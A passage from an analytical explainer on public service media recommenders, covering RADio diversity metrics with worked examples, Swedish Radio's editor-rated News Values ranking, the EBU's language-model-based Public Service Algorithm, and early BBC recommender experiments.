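The lists have no article in common. Yet a pairwise diversity score like ARD's, calculated from broad subject labels, would be 0 for all four, because each list covers only sport or only housing. Replacing one housing article with the match report would raise the score, whichever model the newsroom followed. Finer labels would help, but someone would still have to decide whether to label articles by party, by speaker or by tone.

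Vrijenhoek and colleagues consider none of the models better than the others and leave the choice to each media organisation. A public broadcaster has less freedom to choose, because a purely liberal recommender would fit poorly with its duty to inform everyone, and a purely critical one could conflict with its duty of impartiality. Helberger thought commercial services were the least likely to adopt the critical model, so public media could partly fill the gap. A broadcaster could also combine models, with one row that follows the viewer's tastes and another that presents a debate. The Dutch broadcaster's wish for both recognition and understanding suggests such a combination.

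### Measuring the distance from a chosen mix

The 2020 paper proposed five metrics, known as DART, to go with the models. Their scales differed (one ran from −1 to 1, another from zero to infinity), and only one metric took account of the order of the list. *RADio* (Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues, 2022) rebuilt all five on a single formula. The name stands for "rank-aware divergence metrics to measure normative diversity", where "normative" refers to how things ought to be. The formula compares the mix of articles in a recommendation list with a reference mix and gives the difference as a number from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common).

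The calculation starts with how much of the list each category takes up. An article in first place counts fully, one in second place counts half, one in third place a third, and so on, because people are less likely to see articles further down:

Q(x) = sum of 1/rank over the articles in category x / sum of 1/rank over all articles

If P(x) is the share of category x in the reference mix, and M(x) is the average of P(x) and Q(x), the score is

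score = √( ½ × Σ P(x) × log2(P(x)/M(x)) + ½ × Σ Q(x) × log2(Q(x)/M(x)) )

The expression under the root is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Unlike the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which DART used for two of its metrics, it gives the same result when the two mixes are swapped and cannot become extremely large when a category is almost absent.

Suppose Eva's newsroom recommends four articles about the housing bill, the first two supporting it and the last two opposing it. Without rank weighting, each side makes up 50% of the list. Rank weighting gives the four articles weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, which add up to 25/12. The first two account for 18/12 of that, so the supporting side gets 72% and the opposing side 28%.

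The reference mix depends on the model. Let three quarters of all the newsroom's articles on the bill support it. A participatory newsroom reflects that proportion. A deliberative one gives each side half, and a critical one inverts the proportion to help the weaker side. For the deliberative target, the weighted calculation is

√( ½ × (0.5 × log2(0.5/0.61) + 0.5 × log2(0.5/0.39)) + ½ × (0.72 × log2(0.72/0.61) + 0.28 × log2(0.28/0.39)) ) = 0.19

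| Target | Supporters / opponents | Score without rank weighting | Score with rank weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective (participatory) | 75% / 25% | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Equal (deliberative) | 50% / 50% | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| Inverse (critical) | 25% / 75% | 0.22 | 0.41 |

A lower score means the list is closer to the target. The list matches the deliberative target exactly without rank weighting, but with weighting it almost matches the participatory (reflective) target and is far from the critical (inverse) one. If the newsroom puts the opponents' articles first, the weighted scores for those last two targets swap, though readers get the same four articles.

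The result therefore depends on an assumption about how people read. With weights of 1/rank, the first of the four articles gets 48% of the attention. Vrijenhoek and colleagues chose this steep discount because news readers open only a small fraction of the articles offered. With the gentler discount that NDCG uses, the supporters' share would be 64% instead of 72%. On a television screen that displays four tiles side by side, the share could be closer to 50%. A broadcaster could estimate it from its own data on which positions people look at or click.

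All five metrics use this formula, but they compare different things.

| Metric | What it compares | With what | What the models ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Topics and difficulty of the list | The user's reading history | Liberal: low scores; participatory: high for topics, low for difficulty |
| Fragmentation | News events in one user's list | Other users' lists | Liberal: high; participatory and deliberative: low |
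| Activation | Strength of emotion in the articles | Available articles | Deliberative: low; participatory: medium; critical: high |
| Representation | Political viewpoints | Available articles, or an equal or inverse mix | Participatory: reflective; deliberative: equal; critical: inverse |
| Alternative voices | People from minority and majority groups | Available articles | Participatory: medium; critical: high |

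Fragmentation concerns the common forum that universality requires. Two readers who get different articles about the same housing bill still count as sharing an event, so personalisation doesn't automatically raise the score. This improves on simple overlap between lists, which treats any two different articles as having nothing in common.

### What the test on news data showed

Vrijenhoek and colleagues tested the metrics on MIND, a public data set with the behaviour of a million users of Microsoft's MSN News over six weeks in autumn 2019. They compared four neural recommenders with two simple methods, one that recommended the most popular articles and one that chose at random. The recommenders chose from the articles that MSN had already shown each user, rarely more than twenty.

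| Metric | Neural recommenders | Most popular | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration (topic) | 0.57–0.58 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Calibration (difficulty) | 0.35–0.36 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Fragmentation | 0.88–0.90 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Activation | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Representation | 0.12–0.14 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| Alternative voices | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

The neural recommenders matched users' past topics most closely, as they are trained to do. Rank weighting helped to tell methods apart. Without it, one neural recommender scored much like the popularity method on fragmentation. Rank weighting also made the scores settle after about ten articles, because later positions carry so little weight.

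Vrijenhoek and colleagues suggest that a public service organisation with participatory values would do better with the neural recommenders, because they have low fragmentation and activation. The table supports this only weakly. A fragmentation score of about 0.9 is low compared with 0.94 for random lists, but on a scale that ends at 1 it means that two users' lists have very little in common. The activation scores measure how far the emotional mix of a list differs from that of the available articles, not how emotional the list is, so a recommender that reproduced the mix on a day of angry articles would score close to 0.

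DART's activation score was positive when a list was more emotional than the supply and negative when it was calmer. The common formula gave up this information about direction in exchange for comparable scores. The loss matters most for the critical model, which the researchers say calls for high divergence in representation and alternative voices. They note that random selection scores best on both, but rather than recommend it, they suggest that developers adjust or directly optimise their recommenders. Optimising for high divergence could push a list far in the wrong direction, because the score doesn't show which way the list diverges.

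Suppose 80% of the available articles present a majority view and 20% a minority view. One list leaves out the minority view and another doubles its share to 40%. The first list's divergence from the available articles is 0.33 and the second's is 0.19, so a system that maximised divergence would choose the list without the minority view. The problem disappears if the newsroom sets the inverse mix, 20% majority and 80% minority, as the target and minimises divergence from it. The first list then scores 0.78 and the second 0.35. The 2020 paper recommended this for representation, and a newsroom that adopts RADio should do the same.

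### The labels behind the scores

Calculating these metrics requires labels for every article. The topic labels came with the MIND data, but Vrijenhoek and colleagues had to extract the rest automatically from the text. They estimated difficulty with a standard readability formula and emotion with a sentiment analysis program. They grouped articles about the same event by comparing their words within a moving three-day window. For viewpoints, they identified the people and organisations in each article and looked them up in the database Wikidata to find politicians and parties. Metrics based on simple labels showed clear differences between recommenders, but those based on complicated labels did not. Either the recommenders treated viewpoints much alike, or the labels were too poor to show a difference. The researchers couldn't check which, because they had no correctly labelled articles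 for comparison.

Rank weighting gives errors near the top of a list a large effect on the score. If the software misreads the first of Eva's four articles as opposing the housing bill, the supporters' share drops from 72% to 24% and the score against the reflective target rises from 0.03 to 0.44, which makes a good participatory list look bad. The same mistake in fourth place would matter much less. Errors in both directions may partly cancel out over thousands of lists, but systematic errors, such as missing the members of a new party that Wikidata doesn't yet cover, will not.

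Even when a label is correct, an article attacking a party adds to that party's presence, because the software counted which politicians each article mentioned. The formula also treats all categories as equally different, so replacing one left-wing party with another changes the score as much as replacing it with a far-right party of the same size.

Minority voices are even harder to measure. The test counted a person as a minority voice if the software couldn't link the name to a Wikipedia page. By this rule, a white shopkeeper without a page is a minority voice, while a well-known Muslim member of parliament is not. Vrijenhoek and colleagues call the method largely oversimplified. According to the 2020 paper, the obvious alternatives also have problems. Software that guesses gender from text usually allows only two answers and therefore misclassifies transgender people. Ethnicity is largely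 a social construct, so there may be no objective label for it. And an article may mention a minority person only because someone else is speaking badly about them.

Staff could label the people in a broadcaster's own programmes by hand, but they would then be keeping records of religion, ethnicity or sexuality. One library interviewee said the system would also need this sensitive information about users, to decide whether a programme reflects them or broadens their horizons.

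### Who sets the target?

RADio still requires the choice that Van Cuilenburg described, but makes it explicit. At ARD, more difference always counted as better, and random selection scored highest on every public value metric. With a target, a list can be diverse enough, and random selection does well only if the available articles match the target. A supervisory board can also discuss a target such as "each side gets half the space" more easily than a distance between embeddings.

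Even the modest-sounding reflective target involves several decisions. The 2020 paper describes a perfect score as representative of the opinions in society, but the formula compares the list with the available articles. If a newsroom rarely interviews tenants, a recommender that hardly shows them gets an excellent score. Vrijenhoek and colleagues suggest using outside sources, such as the size of parties in government or official population statistics, and add that each has drawbacks. A target based on seats in parliament leaves out movements that haven't yet stood for election, and may become outdated as party support changes between elections. A broadcaster could instead learn a target from its editors' past schedules, which would carry over their judgement along with any habits it wanted to correct.

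VRT's taste score also has a target, an equal share for each of six categories, but VRT applies it to what people watch rather than to what the system recommends. Editors chose the categories, which are mostly genres, so the score, like the entropy measure, doesn't distinguish between viewpoints. It also isn't obvious that citizens should divide their time evenly between genres. VRT's Director Connection, who heads the department that runs the streaming service, would like to give a sports programme about community building a higher value than a football match. At the time of the interview, the two had the same value in the algorithm.

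The manager of VRT MAX told Iordache and colleagues that the data team no longer talked much about the taste-broadening algorithm, because it was working and other priorities had taken over. A contested definition probably needs continued discussion, with regular opportunities for people to reconsider it.

### From evaluation to steering in 2025

*RADio* proposes its metrics as an evaluation target and doesn't offer its scores as thresholds for "diverse" recommendations, though it allows that developers might optimise for them. Some research from 2025 moves in that direction. *D-RDW* (2025) describes a recommender that uses random walks between users and the articles they have read, then resamples the results to fit preset goals for features such as sentiment and political party. The recommender achieved the top score on almost all the RADio metrics and needs less computation than heavier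 models, so a newsroom could update its lists more often. The paper reports that accuracy in its comparison was poor by usual standards and attributes this to the difficulty of predicting news clicks.

For activation and representation, however, *D-RDW* aims for large differences between the recommendations and the underlying data. A top score shows that the method can move a list away from the supply, but not whether it moved the list towards the voices a newsroom wanted to hear, as the 80/20 example illustrates. A newsroom would need to report the shares alongside the score.

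*Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) is more careful on this point and states that a RADio score is neither good nor bad in itself. It applies the metrics earlier, when the system selects candidates for later ranking, so it switches off rank weighting. It looks at frames, the angles from which articles present a story, instead of parties. One article might frame the housing bill as a question of cost and another as one of fairness. *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (2025) also uses frames. Frames can distinguish two articles on the same topic that mention the same politicians, which neither topic labels nor a list of party names can do.

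The new label also changed the meaning of one of the metrics. In the original, "alternative voices" concerns people from minority groups. In *Democratizing News Recommenders*, the metric measures how far the frames of the candidate articles differ from those in the user's reading history. If a banker usually reads about the cost of housing, an article by another banker about its fairness could score high, even if it includes no tenants' views.

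## Swedish Radio and the European Public Service Algorithm: scoring each story for public service value

Editors at Swedish Radio (Sveriges Radio, or SR), Sweden's national public radio broadcaster, rate every news story by hand before publication, and a system called News Values sorts the stories by those ratings and by age. SR therefore doesn't have to guess from an article's wording whose voices it contains, as the software behind *RADio* did. ZDF and ARD used public value metrics mainly to evaluate recommenders that learned from viewing data, whereas SR made public value part of the ranking objective itself.

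SR has about 1,900 staff in more than 50 places in Sweden. In 2020 Olle Zachrison, then its head of digital news development, explained why it wanted the system. SR ran about 40 news playlists and web pages: a national one, one for each of its 26 local stations, several for subjects such as sport and science, and around ten in languages such as Finnish and Arabic. Editors spent many hours ordering the stories by hand, and the order depended on who was at the desk.

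### How a rating becomes a position

The process has four steps:

1. A reporter files a clip of one to two minutes, which must make sense without a presenter's introduction.
2. An editor rates the clip on three things: its magnitude, the "SR values" it fulfils and its life span.
3. The system turns the ratings into a score, which determines the clip's place in the playlist and on the website.
4. The score starts falling as soon as SR publishes the clip.

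Magnitude has four levels. "Extraordinary" is for the story that clearly dominates the day. "Large" is for SR's own exclusives and for important events that concern many people. "Standard" is for average stories with new and relevant information, and "light" is for narrower or more curious items that add to the mix. Editors use checklists to help them choose a level. Zachrison told Hamburg Media School that they ask, for example, whether a story affects a lot of people and whether SR is the first to report it.

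The SR values represent the public service side of the rating. Editors consider whether

- the story comes from an area or community that SR rarely covers, which it calls a blank spot
- it contains unique voices of people whom the event affects or concerns
- the reporter is on location
- the report conveys strong emotions
- it tells its story compellingly in sound
- the idea came from dialogue with listeners.

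A story's life span can be short, standard or long. Traffic news and sports results have short life spans because they soon become useless, while an investigation may stay relevant for weeks.

In Zachrison's example, a significant story that does well on the SR values and has a standard life span might get 25 points, enough to lead the list on a normal day. A couple of hours later, a new clip of standard magnitude with an average rating on the SR values will overtake it. He doesn't say how many points each rating is worth or how fast the score falls, so the rest of the arithmetic here uses invented numbers.

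Suppose a light clip gets 4 points, a standard one 8, a large one 15 and an extraordinary one 30. Each SR value adds 2 points. The score halves every hour for a clip with a short life span, every two hours for a standard one and every six hours for a long one. A large story with five SR values then starts with 15 + 10 = 25 points, and a standard story with three SR values starts with 8 + 6 = 14. The older clip stays ahead for

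time in the lead = halving time × log2(older clip's starting score / new clip's score)

| Older clip | Starting score | Short life span | Standard life span | Long life span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, five SR values | 25 | 50 min | 1 h 40 min | 5 h |
| Standard, six SR values | 20 | 31 min | 1 h 2 min | 3 h 5 min |
| Large, no SR values | 15 | 6 min | 12 min | 36 min |

In this scheme, a higher score on any of the three ratings keeps a story at the top for longer. With five SR values, the large story stays ahead of a new average clip for almost an hour and a half longer than it would with none. A standard story with all six also outranks a large one with none. SR may not allow this, since *What can newsrooms learn from Swedish Radio AI strategy?*, an interview with Zachrison on the European media site The Fix, describes magnitude as the most important of the three ratings. But any weighting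 determines how many SR values make up for one step in magnitude, and therefore how much public service value counts relative to ordinary news value.

If the two starting scores are equal, the logarithm is zero and the newer clip always comes first, so the more the ratings cluster, the closer the playlist comes to a list of the latest news. Something close to this happened after local newsrooms began to let the system arrange their lists in September 2020. Zachrison reported that it had been harder than expected to get local desks to use the whole range of ratings. They rated most clips "standard", which left too little difference between the scores for a dynamic mix.

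The editors weren't necessarily careless, since SR defines "standard" as average and most stories are average. The rating is also the safest choice for an editor who doesn't want to tell a colleague that months of work count as "light", or to defend calling a council meeting "large". A desk gains nothing in its own playlist by rating everything highly, because only the relative order matters there, but it could gain attention elsewhere. SR's national news team uses the scores to find the most interesting stories from around the country, according to Radio World's report on the project's 2021 prize, *Sveriges Radio receives EBU tech innovation award*.

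Editors who think a clip is in the wrong place can move it by changing its ratings. Zachrison leaves the ratings to the local desks, partly to reduce the risk of metropolitan bias. The people who rate a story therefore work beside those who produced it, so they know its importance well but have little distance from it.

### A public value rating that SR checked against listening

SR has described the ratings as a success with the audience. In *Technology and values aligned*, an article for the technology company Autentika based on an interview with Zachrison, Kocik (2023) gives one of the two figures in circulation, writing that stories with SR's public service values "achieve 28% more engagement". The sentence is her own, not a quotation, and she doesn't say what counted as engagement, how many stories the analysis covered or who carried it out.

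The other figure has a clearer origin. Zachrison, the person responsible, told The Fix that an analysis of 32,600 clips had found 30–40% higher listenership for stories that combined high general news value with a high SR value. The account is first-hand, but it is still a result reported in an interview, and it doesn't match the 28%. The two figures may come from different analyses, or from different comparisons within the same one. Because the 30–40% is for stories that rated high on both values, some of the difference in listenership may be due to magnitude, as people tend to listen to big news whether or not the reporter is on location.

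Both figures have a further problem, because the ratings decide a clip's position and its position affects how many people hear it. Suppose 1,000 people start a playlist, and after each clip 10% of those still listening leave. The fourth clip then has 729 listeners, so the first has 37% more. Moving a clip up three places could produce the whole reported difference even if listeners liked every clip equally. SR could check this by randomly swapping neighbouring clips for a small share of listeners and seeing whether clips with more SR values still did better in the same position. Position would matter less if the analysis measured the share of each clip that people heard, but neither article states that it did.

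SR introduced the SR values to express something that audience figures don't capture, then used audience figures to show that they worked. The result is useful inside the organisation because it reassures colleagues that public service reporting doesn't drive listeners away. But it doesn't validate the ratings, because they would not have been proved wrong if clips with high SR values had had 28% fewer listeners. A story from a rarely covered village may well interest fewer people and still fulfil the remit. A more direct test would be whether rarely covered places have had more airtime since 2020, and whether people who live there think the coverage is fair.

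### What managers did with the ratings

The system also gave SR its first record of how its editors had judged every story. At about 350 clips a day, the archive grows by more than 120,000 rated clips a year. Zachrison saw it as a benefit for listeners, who could, for instance, catch up on the most important news from any period they chose, while managers found other uses for it.

Rolandsson, Widholm and Rahm-Skågeby (2022), in *Managing Public Service*, studied the project through observations in the organisation and interviews with managers. They found that the project, whose visible purpose was to sort news automatically, also generated data about journalists' work. Managers thought of these data as a kind of capital. They used the data to learn more about the organisation's inner workings, which made its activities easier to audit. The data also helped to standardise how editors across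 SR valued news. The managers hadn't planned these uses at the start, and they emerged as the project went on.

By 2020 standardisation had become an official aim. Zachrison's list of objectives begins with using the same rating system across the company, and he told Hamburg Media School that 26 local stations can't have completely different ideas of what makes a story important. This is in tension with leaving the ratings to the local desks. The closure of a sawmill may be the most important event of the year in a town of 5,000 and a minor item in Gothenburg. If both desks rate the story by its importance to their own listeners, one will correctly choose "extraordinary" and the other "light". A manager who compares the ratings will see inconsistency, and the national team may not know which rating to follow.

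Karlstad University's *When numbers govern the news* presents Carina Tenor's doctoral thesis, which compares Swedish newsrooms, including SR's, with hospitals and schools under New Public Management, a management system based on measurement. Tenor points out that journalists, like nurses and teachers, have professional ideals that don't always show up in measurable data. SR's case is unusual because its metrics are based on those ideals. A reporter who rejects a click target as not what journalism is for will find it much harder to object to a record of how often she interviewed the people affected.

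### Did reporters do better work or just score better?

Zachrison reports that SR's evaluation found the system encouraged reporters to get out of the office more often, a result SR was particularly proud of. Rating each story also started discussions in the newsroom. Editors would ask why an investigation that had taken months was only "standard", and whether the reporter could add a personal experience or a unique perspective.

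Independent research supports much of this. *From algorithmic value to journalistic practice* (2026) is an ethnography based on long observation of SR between 2018 and 2023. It examines how SR turned public service radio's obligation to remain distinct from other media into categories that editors apply to each clip. After SR introduced the system, reporters spent less time at their desks and worked more creatively with sound. They aimed for what the study calls radiophonic authenticity, meaning sounds that let listeners hear where the reporter is and that she is there in person.

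The study's main argument is that the most important effects on the organisation came from the categories and a feedback loop, rather than from the computer's sorting. The categories raised the standing of certain kinds of reporting, and the feedback loop let managers use the ratings to audit work continuously and intervene. Evidence from the early playlists fits this argument. Sorting can't have had much effect while most clips had the same magnitude rating, but discussions about the categories had already begun.

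SR might therefore have achieved a good part of the effect with just a checklist. The automation probably still helped, because a playlist can't sort unrated clips, which gave editors a reason to fill in the ratings every time. People soon stop filling in a form that has no use. An ethnography can show in detail how such a change comes about, but it is less suited to measuring the size of the change or separating it from others in the same years, such as the move from radio bulletins to short clips.

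The change looks like a success by the standard of SR's remit, because a broadcaster for the whole population should visit places that rarely appear in the news, and SR got its reporters to do so. Metrics normally influence which programmes people see, but reporters knew about this rating in advance, so it influenced which stories they made. Ranking finished programmes can't do that. Grün's complaint that a recommender can't create diverse content therefore doesn't apply to this rating.

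In his 2023 dissertation on SR's playlists, Torbjörn Rolandsson found that managers, who pictured a distracted digital listener, encouraged journalists to make clips shorter, get to the point faster and add appealing ambient sounds. SR wanted the playlists to keep it distinct from commercial media, but he concludes that the boundary between public service and commercial news work often became unclear in practice. He still sees a difference in the data used to automate news flows, since most commercial media rely heavily on audience behaviour and SR relies on its editors' classifications.

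Some of the six SR values are easier than others to satisfy without doing the work behind them. The table compares the reporting each value is meant to encourage with a shortcut to the same rating. The examples are invented, and an attentive editor would catch some of the shortcuts.

| SR value | What it is meant to encourage | A cheaper way to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely covered places | Covering a village's fight to keep its school | A trivial story from the same village |
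| Voices of those affected | Interviews with tenants who face eviction | A few words from whoever is at the bus stop |
| On location | Finding out what is happening inside a closing mill | Reading out a press release at the mill's gate |
| Strong emotions | Letting a grieving family tell their story | Using the angriest ten seconds of an interview |
| Compelling audio storytelling | Explaining a complicated event through scenes | Adding birdsong or machine noise |
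| Dialogue with listeners | Investigating a listener's tip | Asking for comments on a story already under way |

Reporting from a rarely covered village is part of the public value itself, so even a trivial story gives the people there some presence in the news. Background noise only indicates that a reporter has been somewhere and paid attention. The more a criterion rewards signs like this, the more a story's rating can rise without any benefit to the listener. A commercial producer would also want strong emotions and compelling storytelling, so these criteria are the most likely way an interest in audience size could influence a public value score.

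The ratings also don't account for the work a reporter gives up to cover a story. A reporter who drives 90 minutes each way to interview two residents has three hours less to read the council's budget, yet the trip may earn three SR values and the reading none. The magnitude and life span ratings partly make up for this, since an exclusive from the budget could count as "large" and have a long life span. But most days at the desk don't produce an exclusive, and routinely checking documents is as much a part of informing the public as reporting from the square.

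The system probably improved SR's coverage in the ways that its categories describe directly, but also pushed reporting towards a certain sound where the categories describe style. To tell these effects apart, SR's editors could check a sample of finished clips each month and ask whether an interview or reporting trip added anything listeners needed to know. This would take them far less time than the manual sorting that the system replaced. None of the six values covers impartiality or balance, so SR, like ZDF, depends on its editors for both.

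### A language model as the rater

SR's approach depends on editors who know the story, which becomes impractical when stories come from other newsrooms in many languages. *A European Perspective*, an EBU news exchange, lets public broadcasters republish each other's reports in translation. *tech-i* (2021), the EBU's technology magazine, reports that the exchange began in July 2021 with ten members, whose editors cleared the rights to about 175 reports a week. It has since grown to about 2,000 new articles a day. At one minute each, an editor would need more than 33 hours to review one day's articles.

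The Public Service Algorithm is the EBU's answer. Slides from the EBU describe it as the result of a partnership between Swedish Radio and the French broadcaster France Télévisions, open to all members. A large language model, software that has learned from huge amounts of text to read and write, takes over the rating. According to Mel and Noir (2025), in *Public Service Algorithm*, a steering committee made up mainly of senior editors from the participating broadcasters first drew up the criteria in 2022. There are four:

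- **Cross-border relevance:** the story has a universal side that interests a broader European audience.
- **Forward-looking:** it presents innovative and constructive approaches to universal problems.
- **Diversity:** it concerns under-reported communities and adds new voices and perspectives.
- **In-depth analysis:** it helps people understand important issues through expert analysis based on facts.

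*The Public Service Algorithm (PSA)*, a one-page explanation from YEP News, the exchange's public news aggregator, says that the model scores every article from 0 ("not at all") to 5 ("very strong") on each criterion. Editors can see the model's reasons and adjust the score, and YEP News says this feedback improves the system over time. In mid-2025, YEP News was testing the algorithm to preselect articles for its page and asking readers for comments. In April that year, the EBU's *AI-assisted news production and curation in the spotlight at editors' workshop* (2025) reported on a two-day meeting of 20 journalists at the Constructive Institute in Aarhus, where the team consulted editors on the algorithm's development.

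The criteria only partly follow the EBU's values. The project's funding application promised an algorithm that would incorporate the key public service values that EBU members agreed in 2012. Of those six values, only diversity has a criterion of the same name. In-depth analysis corresponds roughly to excellence. Universality, in the sense of reaching everyone, and accountability are properties of the whole service, not of individual articles. "Forward-looking" resembles innovation, but it concerns solutions in the news, while the EBU's value concerns what broadcasters do themselves.

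YEP News explains the four scores but not how they are combined, which also matters. Suppose an editor adds them up. The following articles and scores are invented.

| Article | Cross-border | Forward-looking | Diversity | Depth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refugees run a successful housing cooperative | 3 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 15 |
| How six countries control rents | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 13 |
| Officials took bribes for building permits | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 6 |

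The bribery story comes last because it offers no solution, gives no new community a voice and concerns only one city, yet exposing officials who take bribes is one of the clearest reasons to have public service news. An editor who accepted any article with a 5 on at least one criterion would keep all three. Mel and Noir expect editors to use the scores as a threshold for selection, so the choice between a minimum total and a minimum on any one criterion would change the page considerably. YEP News has also added a separate Constructive News Algorithm for its collection of constructive stories. Constructive Institute's *Constructive News Algorithm* describes how editors in the exchange use it as a filter. An article about solutions can therefore benefit from both systems, while the bribery story has only one criterion in its favour.

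Like the Dutch broadcaster's public value score, the algorithm scores each article separately, so it can't detect that a page holds ten articles about the same protest.

### How well do the model and the editors agree?

Mel and Noir, who both work for the EBU, tested the idea on 30 articles chosen at random from the exchange. People checked the English translations. Of the 30 experienced editors the researchers recruited from the participating broadcasters, 27 rated articles independently, though not all rated every one. Eight language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, two versions of Meta's Llama and Mistral Large, rated the same articles. Each model got a separate prompt for each criterion and wrote its reasons before giving a number, because models usually answer better when they reason first.

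The editors gave mostly low scores on three of the four criteria. For diversity, the most common score was 0, given 293 times. Since 27 editors could rate 30 articles at most 810 times, at least 36% of the diversity ratings were zeros. Scores for the fourth criterion, in-depth analysis, varied more. Editors agreed fairly well on which articles were weak, but they often gave other articles very different scores, with the lowest and highest about two points apart on average. The paper describes the scale as 1 to 5 in one place, although its results include zeros. It also mentions more than 4,000 ratings, but 27 editors rating 30 articles on four criteria could give at most 3,240.

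The researchers measured the editors' reliability with the intraclass correlation coefficient, which runs from 0 to 1 and shows how far the average of several people's ratings reflects real differences between the articles. They follow a guideline that calls a value below 0.5 poor and one between 0.75 and 0.9 good. The average of a large panel can be reliable even if its members aren't:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

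where k is the number of editors and r is the reliability of a single editor. If r is only 0.2, which is poor, the average of 20 editors reaches 4 / 4.8 = 0.83, which is good. The test therefore compares the models with a panel whose combined judgement may be quite stable. In everyday use, the person who corrects a score is a single editor.

Mel and Noir ranked the 30 articles on each criterion and compared each model's top five with that of the panel of editors. Precision@5 is the share of the model's five that are also among the editors' five. NDCG@5 also accounts for the order of the articles and how high the editors scored them. Mel and Noir describe the agreement as promising and conclude that language models can help automate selection by editorial values.

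Such scores need a baseline. A model that picked five of the 30 articles at random would have an average Precision@5 of 5/30, or 0.17. Its NDCG@5 would be much higher, about 0.44 if the editors' five best articles had average scores of 4, 3.5, 3, 3 and 2.5 and all 30 articles together averaged 1.5. An NDCG@5 of 0.6 would then be only about 0.16 above chance.

The test also differs from the algorithm's actual task. Picking five of 30 articles means finding the top 17%, but if YEP News shows 20 of the 2,000 articles that arrive in a day, the algorithm has to find the top 1%. Nearly all the articles near that cutoff will be good, and a random sample in which editors gave mostly low scores on three criteria contains few such articles. The test can therefore show that a model separates strong articles from weak ones, but not that it chooses well among the strong ones.

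The editors and the models also got different instructions. The committee kept the definitions short, trusting experienced journalists to fill in the rest, while the team wrote longer prompts with examples for the models. Mel and Noir were careful to extend the definitions without reinterpreting them, but they say that turning descriptions for people into instructions for models remains a challenge. An example can easily narrow a criterion. If a prompt uses Roma and Sami people as examples of under-reported communities, a model may overlook deaf people or seasonal farm workers.

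The eight models date from 2024, and newer ones are much more capable. They might understand complicated articles better, which would help them score depth. They won't settle whether a story about a small island is diverse or merely remote if the editors disagree, and it is uncertain what a model learns from the editors' corrections. Suppose the panel's average for an article is 2, the model also gives it 2, and an editor who cares strongly about islands changes the score to 4. The system then treats one person's opinion as the correct answer. If several editors corrected the same article, at least for a sample of articles, their scores would show whether the model had made a mistake or the editors differed.

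Editors are also most likely to correct the scores of articles they see. If the model gives 5 to a dull article, it appears high on the list and somebody will probably lower the score. But few editors will open an excellent report on seasonal farm workers that the model scored 0, so the mistake will probably go uncorrected. Editors could look for such mistakes with little effort by reading 20 articles a day, drawn at random from those the model scored low.

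This problem was smaller in SR's system, because someone who knew the story rated every clip. The ratings also reached the reporters, who changed their work in response. A model that scores finished articles for an aggregator can't influence the newsrooms that wrote them in this way unless they see the scores. According to its slides, the EBU plans to make the algorithm a tool for newsrooms at a later stage. Reporters could then check a draft against the four criteria, and some would learn which phrases raise the score. The language model judges only the text, while an editor at SR can also ask a colleague whether she really went to the village.

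## The BBC: editors' approval as the target

The BBC's editors rate the items a recommender has picked, and the recommender goes live only if the scores are high enough. At Swedish Radio, editors instead rate individual stories before publication, and software uses the ratings to rank the stories. The BBC settled on its method after its staff tried to measure public value and concluded that no existing set of metrics captured it.

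### What to optimise

Fields, Jones and Cowlishaw of the BBC argued in *The Case for Public Service Recommender Algorithms* (2018) that the choice of what to optimise is critical to whether a recommender serves the public. They warned that a public broadcaster that buys a ready-made system may treat people as consumers first and citizens second.

Fields and colleagues' alternative goes back to John Reith, the BBC's first director general, who argued in 1930 that a broadcaster would please the public best if it didn't make pleasing the public its policy. They took this to mean that a recommender should offer a balanced mix of information, education and entertainment, some of it unexpected.

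They thought diversity, serendipity, novelty and distinctiveness were promising measures but didn't propose a formula for any of them. They listed ten research questions, including which metrics are worth optimising for, how the balance between them should differ from one service to another, how much accuracy a broadcaster can give up for diversity, and how to study effects that build up over time. The broadcaster has to decide how much loss of accuracy is acceptable, just as it has to choose the weight λ in a ranking formula.

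### A personal radio stream built on editors' labels

The same year, in *Personalising the Public*, Cowlishaw, Burlington and colleagues at the BBC measured that loss for one system, an experimental player that gave each listener a continuous stream of speech programmes. They wanted to keep a strength of ordinary radio that the BBC executive James Purnell described a year later in a speech, *Changing to stay the same with BBC Sounds* (2019). He said that a radio schedule lets people stumble on something unrelated to what they tuned in for, and that algorithms could threaten this.

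The team had listening logs from 1% of users of the BBC's online radio service for six months from January 2017. It first trained a standard matrix factorization model on the programmes each person had heard to the end. It then built its own model, which connected listeners to programmes through labels. BBC staff had given programmes genres and subject tags over the years, but inconsistently, so the team used software to find more subjects in the programme descriptions.

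Suppose Dana has finished a programme about steam engines, labelled "history" and "science", and one about crofters, labelled "history" and "Scotland". Her counts are 2 for history and 1 each for science and Scotland. A programme's score is the sum of her counts for its labels. A feature about Scottish astronomers, labelled "science" and "Scotland", scores 2, even if hardly anyone has heard it, and a comedy quiz scores 0. The team then applied matrix factorization to the table of counts. This gives Dana a small count for archaeology if many people with similar counts also listen to programmes about it.

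The labels also let the player explain its choices. It could show Dana that it had picked the astronomers programme because of "science" and "Scotland". If she removed "Scotland", the programme's score would fall to 1.

Past editorial work thus entered the system as labels, but the measure of variety came from the listening logs:

surprisal = average over the recommended programmes of log2(all users / users who heard the programme)

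Surprisal is the logarithmic version of novelty, calculated from listeners instead of views. A programme that half the users have heard scores 1, and one that only 1 in 1,024 has heard scores 10. The team wanted high surprisal but also wanted listeners to keep some programmes in common, so it measured how much their recommendation lists differed and called this personalisation.

| Measure on past data | Standard model | Label-based model |
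|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| Recall | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| Surprisal | 2.96 | 9.60 |
| Personalisation | 0.82 | 0.94 |

Surprisal was much higher for the label-based model. About one user in eight had heard a typical programme recommended by the standard model, compared with about one in 780 for the label-based model. But recall fell by almost half, more than precision did, and the team had decided to put recall first because listeners in its early research worried more about missing something good than about hearing something unsuitable. Cowlishaw and colleagues also take the higher personalisation score to mean that the overlap between two listeners' streams fell from 18% to 6%, although the formula they print counts shared programmes.

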